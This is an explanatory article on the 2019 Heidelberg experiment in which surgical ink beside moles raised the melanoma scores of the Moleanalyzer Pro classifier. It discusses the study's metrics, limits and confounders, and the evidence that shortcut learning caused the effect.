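# Surgical ink markings and the melanoma scores of commercial skin lesion classifiers

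## How does a melanoma classifier score a mole?

A skin lesion classifier is a program that takes a photograph of a spot on the skin and returns a score for how closely the spot resembles skin cancer. Dermatologists use such programs as a second opinion, mainly when deciding whether to cut out a mole. One of them is Moleanalyzer Pro, made by the German company FotoFinder. In 2019 a group at Heidelberg's university hospital used it to test whether surgical ink on the skin beside a mole changes the score.

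### Moles, melanomas and how doctors tell them apart

A mole, or nevus (plural nevi), is a benign growth of melanocytes, the cells that give skin its pigment. Most adults have a dozen or more. Melanoma is a cancer that starts in the same cells. Surgeons can usually cure it by removing it while it is still thin, but the outlook is far worse once it has spread to other organs, so dermatologists would rather remove a few harmless moles than miss one melanoma. An early melanoma and an irregular nevus can look nearly the same to the naked eye.

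Dermoscopy makes the difference easier to see. The doctor looks through a lit magnifying lens that cuts out glare from the skin's surface and shows the pigment structures underneath, such as networks of fine lines, dots and blue-grey patches. Doctors can score what they see using one of several checklists, such as the ABCD rule, which covers a lesion's asymmetry, borders, colours and structures. A camera on the lens records the dermoscopic image that the classifier uses, which shows a patch of skin perhaps one or two centimetres wide with the lesion near the middle.

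Neither a lens nor a checklist can settle a diagnosis, so researchers treat histopathology as the truth. A pathologist examines thin stained slices of the removed lesion under a microscope. Researchers don't want to remove hundreds of unremarkable moles just to label them, so they rely on follow-up for lesions left in place. A melanoma would normally change within months, so a mole that looks the same a year later is very probably a nevus. In *Robustness of a neural network approved for skin cancer diagnosis*, a Heidelberg test of Moleanalyzer Pro, Zimmermann, Winkler and colleagues required histopathology for the malignant lesions and accepted expert consensus plus at least twelve months of follow-up for the benign ones. Follow-up is weaker evidence, since a slow melanoma can remain unchanged for a year. How much a study relies on it depends on how the researchers select their cases. In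 *Robustness of a convolutional neural network trained on dermoscopic images*, also from Heidelberg, 321 of 350 diagnoses came from histopathology, and only 29 lesions had not been removed.

### From labelled pictures to a score

Moleanalyzer Pro uses a convolutional neural network (CNN), an image classifier that learns visual features from labelled pictures. Its programmers did not give it the ABCD rule or any other description of a melanoma.

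A melanoma classifier treats a picture as a grid of numbers. Moleanalyzer Pro shrinks its images to 299 by 299 pixels, with three colour values for each pixel, so each image becomes about 268,000 numbers. The first layer of the network passes a set of small filters over the grid. Each filter is a block of adjustable weights that gives a high value wherever the pixels beneath it match its pattern, such as a dark dot or an edge between brown and pink. The next layer applies filters to those results, and so on through many layers, so later filters respond to larger and more complicated arrangements. A last step combines the results into a single score between 0 and 1.

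*What is AI?*, an introduction for dermatologists by Du‐Harpur, Watt and colleagues (2020), explains that a filter detects its feature anywhere in the image, because the presence of a feature often matters more than its position. The network therefore applies the same filters to the mole as to the skin at the edge of the image and anything on that skin.

The weights come from training. The developers assemble pictures with known diagnoses and label each one 1 for malignant or 0 for benign. The network scores a picture, and a formula turns the gap between score and label into a penalty. For a score p, a common choice is −ln(p) when the lesion is malignant and −ln(1 − p) when it is benign. A melanoma scored 0.9 gets a penalty of 0.11, and one scored 0.1 gets 2.30. Backpropagation calculates which small change to each weight would lower the penalty, and the training program makes those changes.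 It repeats this over the whole collection many times. The penalty depends only on the score and the label, so it does not distinguish a score based on the lesion's pigment from one based on something else in the photograph.

Developers usually build melanoma classifiers by transfer learning. Du‐Harpur and colleagues describe this method, in which a team takes a network that has already learned to sort images in general and trains it further on pictures of one kind. Moleanalyzer Pro uses Inception-v4, a network design from Google. *Robustness of a convolutional neural network trained on dermoscopic images* reports that the network was further trained on 129,487 dermoscopic images, of which 100,021 show benign lesions and 29,466 malignant ones.

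After training, the weights stay fixed, and the classifier puts each new photograph through the same arithmetic to produce a score. In the user manual for the current generation of the software, FotoFinder (2024) describes the score as an assessment of the lesion's similarity to malignant lesions. The malignant group there covers melanoma, basal cell carcinoma, squamous cell carcinoma, lentigo maligna (an early form of melanoma) and actinic keratosis (a rough, sun-damaged patch that can turn into cancer). Researchers often call the result the melanoma probability score, which can mislead, because a score of 0.8 does not mean that eight in ten such patients have melanoma. Malignant lesions make up 23% of the training images, far more than their share of the moles people have, and training does not tie the score to a particular patient's odds. FotoFinder lists treating the score as a measure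 of how malignant the mole is among the foreseeable misuses by physicians.

Someone has to choose a cut-off to turn a score into a decision. In the 2019 study, a score above 0.5 counted as malignant. The FotoFinder manual uses three bands: a lesion scoring up to 0.2 is inconspicuous, one from 0.21 to 0.49 needs further clarification, and one from 0.50 is "conspicuous" and deserves great attention. Any cut-off discards information. With a cut-off of 0.5, for example, a mole scoring 0.51 is treated the same as one scoring 0.99 but differently from one scoring 0.49.

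### Sensitivity, specificity and AUC

Sensitivity is the share of melanomas that the classifier calls malignant. Specificity is the share of benign lesions that it calls benign. Lowering the cut-off raises sensitivity but reduces specificity, so the classifier catches more melanomas and doctors also refer more harmless moles for surgery.

A third measure, the area under the ROC curve (AUC), does not depend on a cut-off. The ROC curve plots sensitivity against the rate of false alarms at every possible cut-off, and the area under it equals the probability that a random melanoma scores higher than a random benign lesion. An AUC of 1.0 means every melanoma scores higher than every benign lesion, and 0.5 means the ranking is no better than chance.

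These measures can give very different results. For example, in a hypothetical set of 100 nevi and 10 melanomas, something in the photographs might add 0.30 to the score of every nevus but leave the melanoma scores unchanged.

| Lesions | Original score | Score after the shift |
|---|---|---|
| 20 nevi | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| 70 nevi | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| 10 nevi | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 8 melanomas | 0.95 | 0.95 |
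| 1 melanoma | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 1 melanoma | 0.05 | 0.05 |

With the original scores and a cut-off of 0.5, 90 of the 100 nevi score below the cut-off, so specificity is 90%. Nine of the ten melanomas score above it, so sensitivity is also 90%. Pairing each melanoma with each nevus gives 1,000 pairs, and the AUC is the fraction in which the melanoma scores higher. Nine melanomas score higher than all 100 nevi, and the tenth, at 0.05, scores higher than none, so the AUC is 900/1,000, or 0.90.

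After the shift, only 20 nevi remain below 0.5, and specificity drops to 20%. Sensitivity is unchanged because the melanomas' scores are unchanged. The AUC has hardly changed either. The eight melanomas at 0.95 still rank above every nevus (800 pairs), the one at 0.70 now ranks above 90 nevi and below ten, and the one at 0.05 still ranks above none. That makes 890 of 1,000 pairs, or an AUC of 0.89. For the clinic, however, the change is drastic. The classifier flagged 19 lesions before the shift and now flags 89, but only nine are melanomas in both cases.

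The AUC barely changes because it depends on the order of the lesions' scores, which a uniform increase leaves nearly intact. A study that reported only the AUC would therefore miss the drop in specificity. In this example, a new cut-off of 0.65 would bring specificity back to 90% without missing any more melanomas, but a doctor applies the same 0.5 cut-off to every lesion and has no way to know which photographs have scores raised by 0.30.

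### Moleanalyzer Pro and its regulatory status

FotoFinder's *AI that Thinks Ahead* dates Moleanalyzer Pro to 2017. The doctor takes a dermoscopic image, opens it in the program and requests a score, which the classifier calculates either on FotoFinder's server or on a local installation. The program also traces the lesion's outline and measures its shape and colour, but FotoFinder's manual describes this tracing and the AI score as independent of each other, so the outline does not limit which parts of the image can affect the score. Users of the online version can open a heat map, a coloured overlay of the areas that most affected the score.

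FotoFinder intends the software for pigmented lesions that already look atypical, when a dermatologist wants more information before deciding on a biopsy, and tells users not to confirm a melanoma diagnosis with it. The manual limits the score to lesions between 2 and 20 millimetres across, photographed at 20-fold magnification, and excludes hairy skin and skin near tattoos or other markings. It also excludes darker skin, because the training images came only from types I to III on the Fitzpatrick scale, which runs from I for the palest skin to VI for the darkest.

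A medical device needs a CE mark before a company can sell it in the European Union. The EU's Medical Device Regulation sorts devices into classes I, IIa, IIb and III, from lowest to highest risk. Makers of most class I devices certify the devices themselves, but from class IIa upward an independent testing organisation, called a notified body, must examine the maker's quality system and technical files. Moleanalyzer Pro began in class I. *Regulatory information*, published by NICE, the institute that assesses treatments and devices for the health service in England, lists version 3.4 in that class. It also records the British medicines regulator's view that this mark might not suffice and that the product belonged in class IIa, because a missed diagnosis poses a moderate risk to the patient.

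The reclassification came in 2023, when FotoFinder (2023) announced on 1 August a certificate for class IIa products under the EU regulation. FotoFinder's *Safety and Quality at the Highest Level Thanks to MDR Certification* names TÜV SÜD as the notified body. The company's statement covers its dermoscopy software as a whole, while Zimmermann and colleagues apply the class specifically to Moleanalyzer Pro. The manual of June 2024 covers version 6.1 and later. Customers who use the online score also need an account on the FotoFinder Hub, which is separate software with its own version numbers. The Hub's product label, dated 16 April 2026, declares conformity with the same regulation.

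Certification permits a product's sale but gives little indication of where a health service should use it. In *The technologies*, part of NICE's guidance on AI for urgent skin cancer referrals in England, the committee ruled Moleanalyzer Pro out of scope because FotoFinder does not intend it for sorting those referrals. NICE last reviewed the guidance on 17 March 2026. The 2019 Heidelberg experiment tested a release that predates both the class IIa certificate and version 6.

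### Marker ink and the idea of a shortcut

Surgical skin markers are felt-tip pens that usually contain gentian violet, a strong blue-violet dye that stains the outermost layer of the skin and fades over some days. To point a colleague to a particular mole, a doctor marks the skin beside it with a few dots, a short stroke, an arrow or a circle. The lens covers so little skin that a photograph often shows only part of the marking, such as two or three dots near the border, a streak across one corner, or an arc of the circle along the edge.

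Under magnification, a stroke of ink that looks solid to the naked eye can break up into a violet mesh or a row of dots, because the ink collects in the fine furrows of the skin and thins out on the ridges between them. Some doctors put liquid under the lens, which may loosen the dye and blur the edge of the stroke. A person recognises the ink at once and ignores it, but the network processes it as a group of pixels with unusual colour values, not far from the blue-grey that dermatologists look for in some melanomas.

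In machine learning, a shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but is not part of the disease. If a hospital photographed most of its melanomas under a yellowish lamp, a network could lower its penalty by responding to yellow light. It would then do well on new pictures from that hospital but poorly on pictures from elsewhere. Ink could also become a shortcut if melanomas in the training images were marked more often than nevi.

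## What happened when the same moles were scored with and without ink?

The Heidelberg group first noticed the problem in patients who returned for follow-up. Dermatologists often photograph a doubtful mole twice, some months apart, and compare the pictures, a routine called sequential digital dermoscopy. Winkler, Fink and colleagues (2019) report in *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* that the classifier called some moles malignant once surgical ink showed at the edge of the picture, although the moles had not changed between visits.

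The group had recently reported in *Man against machine* (2018) that a classifier of this kind, built on Inception-v4, did better than most of 58 dermatologists on 100 test images. At the dermatologists' average sensitivity of 86.6%, its specificity was 82.5%, compared with their 71.3%. Winkler and colleagues cite results at this level as their reason for examining the technology's limits before doctors adopt it widely.

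The group's observations in the clinic were suggestive but weak evidence, because two photographs taken months apart differ in many ways besides the ink. The doctor may press the lens harder, centre the mole differently or use another camera, and the mole itself can change too subtly for anyone to notice. The doctor may also have drawn the ink because the mole looked slightly worse that day. To rule out most of these explanations, the group needed pictures of the same mole in the same state, with and without ink.

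### Three pictures of each lesion

Between August and November 2018, Winkler and colleagues analyzed three pictures of each of 130 lesions (107 nevi and 23 melanomas): one without ink, one with ink, and one cropped to remove the ink.

For the nevi, they photographed each mole, drew on the skin beside it with a gentian violet surgical marker, and photographed it again. Each nevus served as its own comparison, so how dark or ragged a mole is affects both of its scores and cancels out when the two are compared. Small differences remain because the lens can't be put back in exactly the same place. The group also ran a check on 20 nevi that helps show whether the ink itself changed the scores.

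The melanoma pictures came from an image library. A surgeon has normally removed a melanoma by the time a picture with a confirmed diagnosis reaches a library, so there is no longer a lesion to draw beside. The group instead used image editing to copy ink markings into the existing pictures. The paper's abstract describes all the lesions as photographed in sequence with and without the marker, but this is true only of the nevi.

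For the third set, the group cropped the pictures by hand to the lesion. The abstract describes the markings as "removed", meaning cropped out rather than washed off or painted over. Cropping also cuts away the surrounding skin and makes the lesion fill more of the frame, so the missing ink is not the only difference between the cropped picture and the original.

The group then ran all three sets through the classifier and compared the scores with the diagnoses, using a cut-off of 0.5. Haenssle, Fink and colleagues used the same cut-off, which they describe as fixed in advance, in *Man against machine reloaded*, a 2020 study of the same product. They also concede that they could not name specific causes for the classifier's wrong answers, because current networks are so hard to interpret. The ink experiment avoids that difficulty for one possible cause, because the researchers only needed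 to see whether the score changed when they added ink and left the mole alone.

### The nevi

The average score of the 107 nevi was 0.16 without ink (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.22) and 0.54 with it (0.46 to 0.62). After cropping, the average was 0.03. Under the bands in FotoFinder's 2024 manual, ink on the skin next to the average nevus would move it from "inconspicuous" to "conspicuous".

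The percentages and AUCs in the table below come from *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance*, and the lesion counts are calculated from the percentages.

| | Unmarked | Marked | Cropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean score of the nevi | 0.16 | 0.54 | 0.03 |
| Specificity (95% CI) | 84.1% (76.0–89.8) | 45.8% (36.7–55.2) | 97.2% (92.1–99.0) |
| Nevi called malignant, of 107 | 17 | 58 | 3 |
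| Sensitivity (95% CI) | 95.7% (79.0–99.2) | 100% (85.7–100) | 100% (85.7–100) |
| Melanomas missed, of 23 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| AUC | 0.969 | 0.922 | 0.993 |

The classifier wrongly classified 17 of the 107 nevi as malignant on clean skin, and 58 when there was ink beside the same moles. At least 41 of the 90 nevi it had classified correctly therefore changed from benign to malignant, and more if any changed in the other direction.

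Chance is a poor explanation for a change this large. If ink made no difference, about as many verdicts should have changed from benign to malignant as the reverse. The published percentages do not show how many changed in each direction, but the least favourable case is that ink cleared all 17 of the original false alarms and created 58 new ones. Even then, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance only a few times in a million. The paper reports a P value below .001 for the drop in specificity, which means that a drop this large would occur in fewer than one in a thousand such studies if ink had no effect.

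Winkler and colleagues illustrate one nevus that scored 0.001 on clean skin, near the bottom of the scale, and 0.981 with ink beside it. When they cropped out the ink, the score fell again. A dermatologist using the program on the inked picture would have seen a nearly maximal warning about a mole that the program had classified as benign without the ink.

The 0.38 rise in the average seems to come from some moles jumping from one end of the scale to the other, rather than from every mole going up by a moderate amount. In all three sets, the mean score of the nevi almost equals the share that the classifier called malignant: 0.16 and 15.9% without ink, 0.54 and 54.2% with ink, and 0.03 and 2.8% after cropping. This would happen if most scores were close to 0 or 1, because each flagged mole would add about 1 to the total and the others almost nothing.

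The 107 unmarked pictures had an average score of 0.16, so their scores add up to about 17. The 17 nevi flagged without ink each scored above 0.5, so they account for at least 8.5 of that total, and the other 90 averaged at most about 0.1. Even if the 41 moles that ink pushed over the threshold were the highest scorers among those 90, their average without ink was at most about 0.2, so ink must have raised many of them from well below the threshold.

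The ink did not affect every mole that way, however. Of the 107 nevi, 49 still scored at or below the cut-off when inked. In the previous section's worked example, every nevus gained 0.30, but the changes in Heidelberg were less uniform, so subtracting a fixed amount from every inked picture's score would not have repaired these scores.

The paper reports an increase of approximately 40% in the false-positive rate. The counts show that this means percentage points, since the rate rose 38 points, from 15.9% to 54.2%. The number of false alarms more than tripled. Sutton (2019), in *Avoid skin markings in dermoscopic images for analysis*, a report for a medical news site, misstated the increase as a rise "to around 40%", which is well below the true rate for inked moles.

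### The melanomas

The melanomas' average score was also higher with ink, but it was already near the maximum without it. The 23 melanomas averaged 0.94 without ink (95% confidence interval 0.85 to 1.00) and 1.00 with superimposed ink (0.99 to 1.00). The difference was not statistically significant at the usual .05 threshold (P = .10).

Most of the gap between the average scores of 0.94 and 1.00 probably comes from a single melanoma. The classifier missed it without ink, so it must have scored 0.5 or less. If it scored close to zero, the other 22 averaged about 0.98. With ink, the average rounded to 1.00, so every melanoma must have scored about 0.88 or higher.

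Once the group had added ink, the classifier called the one melanoma it had missed malignant, which raised sensitivity from 95.7% to 100%. A program that scores nearly everything higher when it sees ink will also score its missed melanomas higher, so this rise doesn't necessarily mean the classifier improved. Like a lower cut-off, the ink also led to more false alarms among the nevi. In the cropped pictures, the classifier also found all 23 melanomas, with only three false alarms.

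With 23 melanomas, each one changes sensitivity by more than four percentage points. The result of 23 out of 23 has a confidence interval that extends down to 85.7%. A classifier that misses one melanoma in ten would get a perfect score on 23 of them about 9% of the time. The experiment therefore gives much stronger evidence about false alarms than about missed cancers. Ink only raised the average scores, so the experiment gives no sign that a mark next to a melanoma would make a classifier miss it.

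### Why the AUC moved so little

Ink lowered the AUC from 0.969 to 0.922, a drop that looks small next to the fall in specificity. The 23 melanomas and 107 nevi form 2,461 melanoma–nevus pairs. The nevus outscored the melanoma in about 76 of these pairs without ink, about 192 with ink, and about 17 after cropping. On average, about three nevi scored higher than each melanoma without ink, eight with ink, and fewer than one after cropping.

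So ink damaged the ranking, and the number of wrongly ordered pairs went up two and a half times. But most inked nevi still scored below most inked melanomas, because the melanomas' scores had risen almost to 1. Each published AUC covers pictures that are either all marked or all unmarked. A clinic's pictures are a mixture, so an inked nevus can also outrank a melanoma that has no ink beside it, and the published AUCs do not cover that case.

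The inked AUC of 0.922 would not have alerted anyone to a problem by itself, because it lies within the range that the product reached in ordinary tests. Haenssle and colleagues measured an AUC of 0.918 for the same product on 100 lesions of many kinds, and 0.939 and 0.926 on two large public image sets. Those lesions were more varied than the Heidelberg nevi and melanomas, and probably harder to classify, so the numbers are not directly comparable.

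The specificity of 45.8%, by contrast, is far lower than in those tests. Haenssle and colleagues found 76.7% on their 100 lesions, and 73.8% and 84.1% on the public sets. In the same study, even dermatologists with less than two years of dermoscopy experience reached 67.7% when they classified lesions as benign or malignant from the dermoscopic image alone.

The cropped pictures gave the best results, with three false alarms against 17 for the clean originals. The originals had no ink to remove, so cropping must also have helped in some other way, which makes it harder to use as proof that ink caused the false alarms in marked pictures. The group also had evidence from heat maps, which highlighted the blue markings.

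### Limits of the study

One of the two main limits Winkler and colleagues state is that they did not confirm the nevi by histology, so a few of the "benign" labels could be wrong. If one or two of the 107 nevi were early melanomas, a few of the false alarms would really be correct, and the specificity figures would be slightly off. This would hardly affect the ink comparison, because each mole has the same diagnosis in both of its photographs.

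The second limit is that most of the patients were fair-skinned people living in Germany. Violet ink contrasts differently with brown skin, so the effect could be larger or smaller in patients with darker skin. The experiment doesn't show which, though the product's intended use also excludes darker skin.

The experiment also used only one dye and one program, so the result may not hold for pens with other dyes. The program has changed since 2018. The network that Winkler and colleagues tested was trained on more than 120,000 dermoscopic images, and Haenssle put the figure at over 180,000 in the 2025 interview. The additional images might weaken or strengthen the response to ink, depending on which of them contain markings.

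The paper cites an entry in the German Clinical Trials Register, where researchers can record what they intend to measure before they start, but *Man against machine* cites the same entry. MedPath's third-party copy of the entry, *Training and validation of an automated diagnostic deep learning algorithm in dermoscopy*, describes a retrospective comparison of an algorithm with dermatologists, with a target of 300 patients and no secondary objectives, and does not mention ink. The registration therefore gives no evidence that the group planned the ink comparison in advance. This would be a serious weakness if the effect were small, since researchers can try several analyses and publish the one that worked, but a jump from 17 false alarms to 58 is much harder to produce that way.

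The paper gives the number of nevi as 123 in one place and 107 everywhere else, and 107 is correct. A specificity of 84.1% corresponds to 90 of 107 nevi, but no whole number out of 123 gives 84.1% or either of the other two specificities. The 107 nevi and 23 melanomas also add up to the 130 lesions in the title of the data set.

### The senior author's ties to the manufacturer

Haenssle disclosed payments from companies that develop devices for skin cancer screening, including FotoFinder, which sells the classifier. *Man against machine reloaded* lists honoraria or travel expenses that Haenssle received from FotoFinder, Scibase, Heine Optotechnik and Magnosco. It also lists honoraria or travel expenses that Andreas Blum, another author of the ink paper, received from FotoFinder. The lead author, Julia Winkler, had nothing to disclose, according to Sutton.

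Besides receiving fees, Haenssle helped develop the prototype of the network with partners from industry and universities. In the 2025 interview he recalls writing to FotoFinder as a young doctor in Göttingen, because his department had no proper device, and receiving one on loan. He says he has felt "a strong connection" to the company ever since.

The payments are not a good reason to doubt the ink result, because the usual worry is that such ties lead researchers to make a product look better than it is, and this result makes it look worse. The payments matter more for the figures on clean and cropped pictures, where a flattering result would suit the company, and for the choice of remedy. The paper advises doctors to keep ink out of pictures meant for analysis, which costs the manufacturer nothing. But Winkler and colleagues also suggest that the network may have learned to associate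 ink with melanoma because marked melanomas predominated in its training images. They recommend that developers, who had included Haenssle, leave markings out of the images used to train future algorithms.

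## Was it the ink that raised the scores?

The Heidelberg group's suggestion about training images matters only if the ink itself raised the scores. To photograph a marked mole, someone rubs a pen over the skin, puts the lens back and takes a new picture, and any of these steps could alter the image in ways other than adding colour. The group's check of 20 nevi addresses most of these possibilities. Their cropped pictures and heat maps are weaker evidence that the ink was the cause.

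### Differences between two photographs of one mole

Moleanalyzer Pro's score varies from one photograph of a lesion to the next even without ink. Zimmermann and colleagues took 2,744 photographs of 385 lesions, repeating shots, rotating the view in 90-degree steps and switching between 30-fold and 40-fold magnification. The score changed by 0.102 on average, and the verdict switched in 7.5% of cases. At that rate, about eight of the 107 Heidelberg nevi would have switched between two photographs, but at least 41 did. The comparison is rough because Zimmermann and colleagues tested a later version of the program and included malignant lesions.

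Other networks are less consistent. Young, Fernandez and colleagues (2021), in *Stress testing reveals gaps in clinic readiness of image-based diagnostic artificial intelligence*, trained their own melanoma classifiers and tested them on repeat photographs of the same lesions from a US veterans' hospital. One representative classifier gave inconsistent results for 24 of 79 lesions (30%), although its AUC was as good as the dermatologists'.

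Even at that rate, random variation would not explain the Heidelberg result, because random switches go in both directions and most of the Heidelberg switches were towards malignant. Any other explanation would have to involve something that differed in the same direction each time.

Other differences between the marked and unmarked photographs could have raised the scores. The group always photographed the nevus before marking it and again afterward. Rubbing the skin with a pen can redden it. The doctor may shift the lens to bring the ink into the frame, which moves the nevus off centre, or press harder the second time, which squeezes blood out of the skin and makes it paler. A camera that sets its colour balance automatically might also shift the colours of the whole picture, including the nevus, when violet ink enters the frame.

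### Ink added by image editing

For 20 of the nevi, the group also added ink to the unmarked photograph by image editing, as they did for all the melanomas. The average score was 0.15 for the unmarked photographs, 0.52 with ink drawn on the skin (in vivo marking) and 0.59 with ink copied from another photograph (superimposed marking).

The superimposed version rules out most other explanations for the higher scores. The marked and unmarked versions come from the same photograph, so lens pressure, framing, lighting, the order of the pictures and the condition of the skin are all the same. The classifier also gives the same score whenever it processes the same pixels. Adding the ink changed only the pixels it covered, and the average score almost quadrupled.

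Editing has weaknesses too. A pasted stroke can have an unnaturally sharp edge and may include a rim of skin from the other photograph. Ink drawn on the skin has neither flaw. If the ink did not raise the scores, editing would have to have raised them in one set of pictures and rephotographing in the other, by coincidentally similar amounts.

The paper found no significant difference between the two kinds of ink (P = .78), but this doesn't show that they act the same. Scores in this study tend to be near 0 or 1, so with 20 nevi a few moles can shift an average a lot, and the test could easily miss a real difference of 0.2. The comparison between ink and no ink matters more for the cause, and both kinds of ink raised the scores by a large amount. The 20 nevi also seem typical, since their averages of 0.15 without ink and 0.52 with it are close to the 0.16 and 0.54 for all 107.

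The same check supports the melanoma results, which rely entirely on superimposed ink. The group later took the same approach with rulers and, according to Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei (2021) in *Skin Deep Unlearning*, found no statistically significant difference between superimposed rulers and real ones.

So the marks raised the scores. The check on 20 nevi alone would establish this, but it does not show which property of the marks was responsible. A stroke of gentian violet is violet, dark, sharp-edged and elongated, and it interrupts an otherwise plain area of skin. Any of these properties could have affected the classifier.

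### What cropping adds

Cropping the pictures to the lesion removed almost all the false alarms, but this does not confirm that ink had caused them. Only 3 remained, compared with 17 on clean skin, so cropping removed at least 14 that ink had not caused.

Cropping removes the surrounding skin along with the ink, and Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei note that a network may use that skin. Cropping also enlarges the mole. Once the program has shrunk the picture to 299 by 299 pixels, a mole that spans a third of the frame is about 100 pixels wide, while the same mole cropped close to its border is nearly 299 pixels wide. The filters stay the same size, so each covers a smaller part of the enlarged mole and may respond to different details.

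A change in size can alter a network's classification without any ink. Young and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which artificial changes to zoom, brightness and contrast altered the predictions of a classifier that had performed as well as dermatologists. *Exploring dermoscopic structures for melanoma lesions' classification* describes another, in which changes such as rotation and zoom switched the classification between melanoma and benign with a probability of 3.5% to 12.2%. Neither account separates the effect of zoom from that of the other changes. *Robustness of convolutional neural networks in recognition of pigmented skin lesions* (2021) reports that three methods reduced networks' sensitivity to small image changes but did not eliminate it.

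Zimmermann and colleagues found Moleanalyzer Pro's reliability consistent at 30-fold and 40-fold magnification, but that change enlarges a mole by only a third, while close cropping can double or triple its width. The improvement in Heidelberg could therefore come from the larger mole, the missing skin, or something else at the edge of the picture, such as dark corners. These appear where the round image from the lens does not fill the rectangular frame. *Dermoscopic Dark Corner Artifacts Removal* (2023) cites work by Pewton and Yap in which large dark corners biased classifiers towards melanoma. Cropping would have removed any dark corners from the Heidelberg pictures.

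The cropped pictures still count against one rival explanation, that the pen or the lens changed the mole itself, for example by pressing blood out of it. Such a change would remain after cropping, so the scores should have stayed high. They fell almost to zero, so the cause was probably in the part that the group cut away.

A cleaner test would remove the ink and leave everything else in place. Inpainting, in which software fills a chosen area to match the surrounding skin, does roughly this. *Dermoscopic Dark Corner Artifacts Removal* describes how Nauta and colleagues used it in 2022 to remove coloured patches from skin pictures and measure the effect on a classifier. Cropping the unmarked Heidelberg pictures in the same way as the marked ones would also have shown how much of the improvement was unrelated to ink.

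### What the heat maps show

The group also made heat maps from the classifier's gradients. In some marked nevi, the pixels that most influenced the score were in the ink, and the nevus itself had little effect. In others, the ink had almost no influence, and adding it hardly changed the score.

A gradient heat map shows only how much the score would change if each pixel's value, taken separately, changed very slightly. The program keeps the weights fixed and carries backpropagation one step further back, to the pixels. For a picture x with score S(x), it calculates the slope ∂S/∂xᵢ for each of the roughly 268,000 numbers in the picture. A common way to draw the map is to take the largest of a pixel's three colour slopes, ignoring their signs, and show it as brightness.

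This method can miss the ink's influence entirely, because it measures the effect of slight changes and removing a stroke of ink is a large one. Suppose a simple network's score rises by 0.5 for each unit of violet in the picture, up to a maximum of 1. A picture with three units of violet scores 1. Removing a tiny amount of violet leaves the score at 1, so the slope is zero and the ink is dark on the heat map, as if it had no influence. Yet removing all the violet drops the score to 0. This problem is most likely for moles that scored close to 1 with ink.

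A heat map gives each pixel a value, so it also can't show which visual characteristic of an object a network is using, as Janizek, Lateef and colleagues (2026) point out in *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models*. They add that some properties, such as a picture's overall brightness, have no location to highlight. If a heat map highlights a stroke of ink, the classifier could be responding to the ink's colour, edge or contrast.

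The maps also depend on the method. In *Global Saliency*, Pfau, Young and colleagues (2019) cite an earlier finding that certain heat maps fail to explain the differences between a trained network and an untrained one. They also object that researchers usually judge maps one at a time and by eye. To get a number, they trained a classifier on 12,563 skin photographs taken without a dermoscope, used a second network to outline the ink, and averaged the heat-map values inside the outline.

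They then tested whether the network made more errors when the heat map highlighted ink. For most diagnoses it did, and accuracy fell as they included pictures with more highlighting on the ink. For melanoma and seborrheic keratosis (a harmless, often dark and warty growth), accuracy rose instead. This would happen if the network treated ink as evidence for those two diagnoses, making it more accurate on them and less accurate on the others. But some versions of their heat map did not predict errors at all.

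The Heidelberg heat maps are more convincing than usual because the group could compare them with the change in score. When a map highlighted the ink, the classifier often gave a false alarm; otherwise, the score did not change. But the maps add little to the evidence for a causal effect that the edited pictures had already provided.

### Does ink resemble a feature of melanoma?

Blue and violet tones also occur in melanoma. Dermatologists look for signs such as the blue-white veil, a hazy blue area without clear structure inside the lesion. The melanin there is brown but looks blue because it lies deep in the skin and the tissue above it scatters blue light back to the lens. A network trained on enough melanomas will probably have filters that respond to such colours. It applies the same filters across the whole image, so they might also respond to gentian violet on the skin nearby.

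The classifier could have learned ink as a shortcut only if its training pictures showed ink more often beside melanomas than beside other lesions. It could mistake ink for a blue-white veil even if no training picture contained a pen mark. Both mechanisms raise the score and put bright pixels on the ink in a heat map, so neither the Heidelberg scores nor the maps can distinguish them. The two could also act together.

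Other marks could help tell them apart, because the two mechanisms predict different results.

| Test picture | If the network learned ink as a sign | If ink resembles melanoma pigment |
|---|---|---|
| The same pen strokes in black, green or red | The score rises for colours that often marked melanomas in training | The score rises less as the colour moves away from blue |
| A soft blue-violet patch, not shaped like a pen stroke | Little change | The score rises much as it does with ink |
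| Ink on bare skin with no mole | The score rises | The score rises, unless the network also needs pigment around the blue |
| Rulers, stickers and other marks that are not blue | The score can rise or fall, depending on the training pictures | Little change |

Ink in colours other than gentian violet is common. *Toward Artifact-Free Dermoscopy* (2026) reports that ink in a 2019 set of pictures from the International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC), which runs a large public archive, is typically black, purple, green, red or blue. Its annotators outlined the ink in each marked picture by hand. A researcher could use outlines like these to recolour the ink without changing its shape, then score the picture again. This would be a low-effort version of the first test in the table.

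The Heidelberg group came closest to the last test. In *Association between different scale bars in dermoscopic images and diagnostic performance*, Winkler, Sies and colleagues (2021) added six manufacturers' scale bars, the small rulers that show a lesion's size, to pictures of 107 nevi and 23 melanomas. They scored the pictures with a later version of Moleanalyzer Pro. Specificity was 87.9% without a bar. Four of the six bars reduced it to between 0% and 43.9%, where 0% means the classifier called every nevus malignant.

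Scale bars are usually thin, evenly spaced lines, so their effect is probably not due to a resemblance to a blue-white veil. Evidently, a mark can cause false alarms without looking like violet ink. The bars might still resemble melanoma in another way, because a row of short dark ticks could set off filters for its dots and streaks. Two of the bars did not significantly reduce specificity, which suggests that a mark's design matters as well as its presence.

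A coloured object beside a lesion can also push a classifier towards a benign verdict. Nauta and colleagues found that a classifier based some of its benign verdicts on coloured patches. When they inserted patches into pictures of malignant lesions, the number of wrong diagnoses rose significantly. These results fit a learned association better than a general tendency to treat bright colours as a sign of cancer.

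Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei showed that a learned association between ink and malignancy is enough to produce an effect like the one in Heidelberg. They trained a different network on ISIC pictures after removing the marked benign lesions and duplicating the marked malignant ones. On the Heidelberg set, its AUC was 0.990 for the unmarked pictures and 0.902 for the marked ones, a larger drop than Moleanalyzer Pro's. But they built the association into the training set on purpose, so the result doesn't show that the commercial product had learned it too.

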